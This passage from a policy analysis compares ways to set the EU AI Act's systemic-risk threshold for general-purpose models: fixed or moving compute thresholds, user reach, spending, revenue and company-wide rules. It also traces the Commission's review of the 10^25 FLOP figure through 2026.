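The reviews therefore matter as much as the new number. Erben and colleagues propose that the regulator consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast efficiency is rising. The regulator can count the models from notifications and track their improvement with benchmarks. Measuring efficiency gains requires expensive experiments that remove improvements from a model one at a time, and Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could fund this work themselves.

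Changing the number twice a year could be difficult. The Commission has to make each change through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council of member-state governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. A change agreed at one review might therefore not take effect until the next. The Commission could still review the number every six months and amend it only when the evidence had clearly changed.

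### Tying the number to the largest run

Erben and colleagues also suggest a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cover GPT-5 but not GPT-4.

Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator would set the threshold at the start of each quarter and apply it to any model trained in that quarter, so developers would know the threshold when planning a run. Because the record for the largest run can only rise, a developer below the threshold would not later end up above it unless someone corrected the estimate behind the record.

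This design fits the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities better than a fixed number does, and it should keep the regulator's workload fairly steady. Kumar and Manning point out that its merits depend on where the danger comes from. A model that is dangerous because of what it can do does not become safer when a competitor trains one ten times larger, yet the rule would then exempt new models of the same size as the first.

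One developer can also have too much influence on the threshold. If a company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise tenfold and exclude models as large as Grok-3, even if the run was wasteful and the model mediocre. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest using the trend across several leading models. As an illustration, a tenth of the geometric mean of the five largest known estimates is 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding a run of 5 × 10^27 would raise that to 4.1 × 10^25, a 2.4-fold increase instead of a tenfold one. Relying only on an extrapolated trend would be riskier, because the threshold calculated from fivefold annual growth, 1.25 × 10^27, is higher than any known training run.

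An outsider can check a model against a moving threshold in the same way as against a fixed one, but also needs to know how much compute the largest training run used. Companies keep this secret, and most public figures are estimates. The Commission could calculate the threshold from confidential notifications and publish only the result, but outsiders would then have to trust its calculation. The Commission also would not be notified of a very large model that its developer never intended to sell in the EU.

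A law could also cover models by rank. Epoch AI, for example, defines frontier models in its database as those that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released. A law using this definition would always cover a predictable number of models, but a developer could not work out its own model's rank without knowing how much compute its rivals had used to train theirs.

### Counting users

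Some harms depend on how many people use a model. A chatbot that gives slightly biased advice to 50 million people could have a large total effect, even if its model is old and was cheap to train. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes measuring "reach", the number of people who interact directly with a model. Developers above certain levels would report how many users they have, including those who connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model.

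Reach is intended to complement compute and capability, and the EU AI Act already gives it some weight. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can consider this when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, but the presumption does not by itself put the model in that category.

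A criterion based on reach, or the number of users, would cover popular models that used little training compute, including distilled ones. It would miss a model with a few hundred users, even if one of them wanted to build a weapon. It also comes too late for some purposes, because nobody knows how many users a model will have until its release, when a regulator can no longer ask the developer to protect the parameters during training.

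Outsiders can estimate a popular service's audience from web traffic and app downloads, but they need the developer's records for an accurate figure. Even those records can miscount users, since one person may have several accounts and a single API customer may have a product that thousands of people use. Counting is hardest for open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without telling anyone.

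### Development spending and revenue

A law could instead cover developers that spend more than a certain sum on building a model. California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act included a limited version of this condition, because it counted only spending on compute.

A broader measure of spending that included experiments, data and staff might have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, unlike a measure of the compute used in their final training runs. Developers would also find it harder to lower the measured total by moving work from the final run into an activity that the compute rules don't count.

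A threshold set as a fixed sum of money rises in compute terms without an amendment, because the same sum buys more compute as chips get cheaper. This suits a regulator who wants to cover only frontier models, but not one who wants to cover every model with a given dangerous ability.

To check a model's cost, accountants can confirm what a company paid for chips or salaries, but they would need rules for dividing that spending among models that share a research team, a data set and a data centre. Listed companies publish audited accounts, but these usually don't give a separate figure for each model. A private company in another country may not publish accounts at all.

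California and New York use revenue to decide who has the heavier duties. Revenue is easier to check because it needs no such division, but it is a weak indicator of what a model can do.

### Rules that attach to companies

All the model-based options require someone to decide what counts as a model. Erben and colleagues say this is getting harder, because developers update their models often, combine parts of several and blur the line between training and use. A company-wide rule avoids much of this difficulty. The company would need one safety framework for everything it trains, including models it uses only internally.

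Officials would also have fewer files to manage, because the 33 models on Epoch's list come from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the models, so an official who knew those three companies well would be familiar with more than half of the list.

California and New York partly regulate companies rather than individual models, by requiring large developers to have a company-wide framework. But both states still use a model's training compute to decide which companies qualify, so the problem of counting compute remains. A law could instead use a company's total spending on AI research, or its control of a large number of chips.

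A company-based rule can cover many harmless models because their developer also trains a dangerous one, and it can miss a small company that distils a strong model cheaply. Lawmakers would have to count affiliates together, as California does for revenue, so that a company could not avoid the rule by putting its most advanced work in a subsidiary. The EU would need new legislation for such a rule, since Article 51(3) lets the Commission change a threshold for models but not replace it with a threshold for companies.

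Meyers and colleagues would rely less on thresholds of any kind. They want every company involved in building or distributing an AI product to share the information that others need to deal with incidents. At present, developers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP have no duty comparable to the monitoring and incident reporting required above that threshold. A light reporting duty for everyone would make a false negative less harmful, because the regulator could learn about a dangerous model from its first serious incident. However, it would give no warning before the harm occurred, and it would burden many small developers.

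| Criterion | What it covers best | What it misses | What an outsider can check | When the figure is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, as now | Large models of the past three years | Efficient and distilled models | The developer's records, chip use, cloud bills | Before training |
| 10^26 FLOP, reviewed twice a year | The very largest runs | Some leading models, possibly including GPT-5 | The same, with more room for error | Before training |
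| A tenth of the largest known run | New models near the frontier | Older capabilities as they spread | The same, plus an estimate of a rival's secret total | Before training, if the regulator fixes it in advance |
| Number of users | Harms that grow with use | Dangerous models with few users | Rough audience estimates; almost nothing for downloaded models | After release |
| Development spending | Costly projects, including their experiments | Cheap copies of strong models | Audited totals, but rarely the share for one model | Roughly before training |
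| Revenue | Companies that can afford compliance | Rich laboratories without products | Audited accounts | After the financial year |
| Company-wide rule | Internal models and frequent updates | Small companies with strong models | Ownership and spending or chips, depending on the test | Before any particular run |

Training compute is the only criterion in the table that is specific to a model and can be checked in some detail before training starts, which is a good reason to keep it for notification. Reach and company-wide rules are more useful as additions, because they address harms and activities that training compute doesn't measure. Kumar and Manning also suggest lighter duties for less risky models. The EU could, for example, keep notification and basic testing at 10^25 FLOP and require the most expensive evaluations only above a higher threshold that is updated as the compute used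 for frontier models changes.

### The Commission's review of the number

The European Commission has treated the threshold as open to review, but by spring 2026 it had not publicly committed to changing it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, in which the Commission ranked its plans for the year. Procedural rules for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models came first. The priorities also included a review of the compute threshold, but the Commission had "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, among other items. It was unclear whether the de-prioritised items would still be finished in 2026.

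Reviewing the threshold before the criteria could create a difficulty, because if the Commission raised the threshold, it would depend more on designating individual models, which clearer criteria would make easier. Reviewing the threshold first makes sense if the Commission mainly wants to supervise fewer models.

By April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not agreed to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. He described whether to update the threshold as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while staying predictable for companies.

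The July amendments to the Act did not change the threshold, so the Commission began enforcement in August with the number negotiators chose in 2023.

Criticism continued in September, when Bertin Martens, a senior fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, said that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP in the next few years and that nobody knew how the AI Office would supervise them. He called for a review of the standard, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* (udn). A count in the hundreds is towards the upper end of Kumar and Manning's interval for 2028 but plausible soon afterwards.

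No delegated act changing the number was known by then, and it is unclear whether the Commission made a decision between September and December 2026. If the Commission raises the threshold, the presumption would probably end for models already on the market that were trained with less compute than the new number. Older models such as GPT-4 would then have a way out of the systemic-risk category, which the rules on individual cases do not clearly provide.
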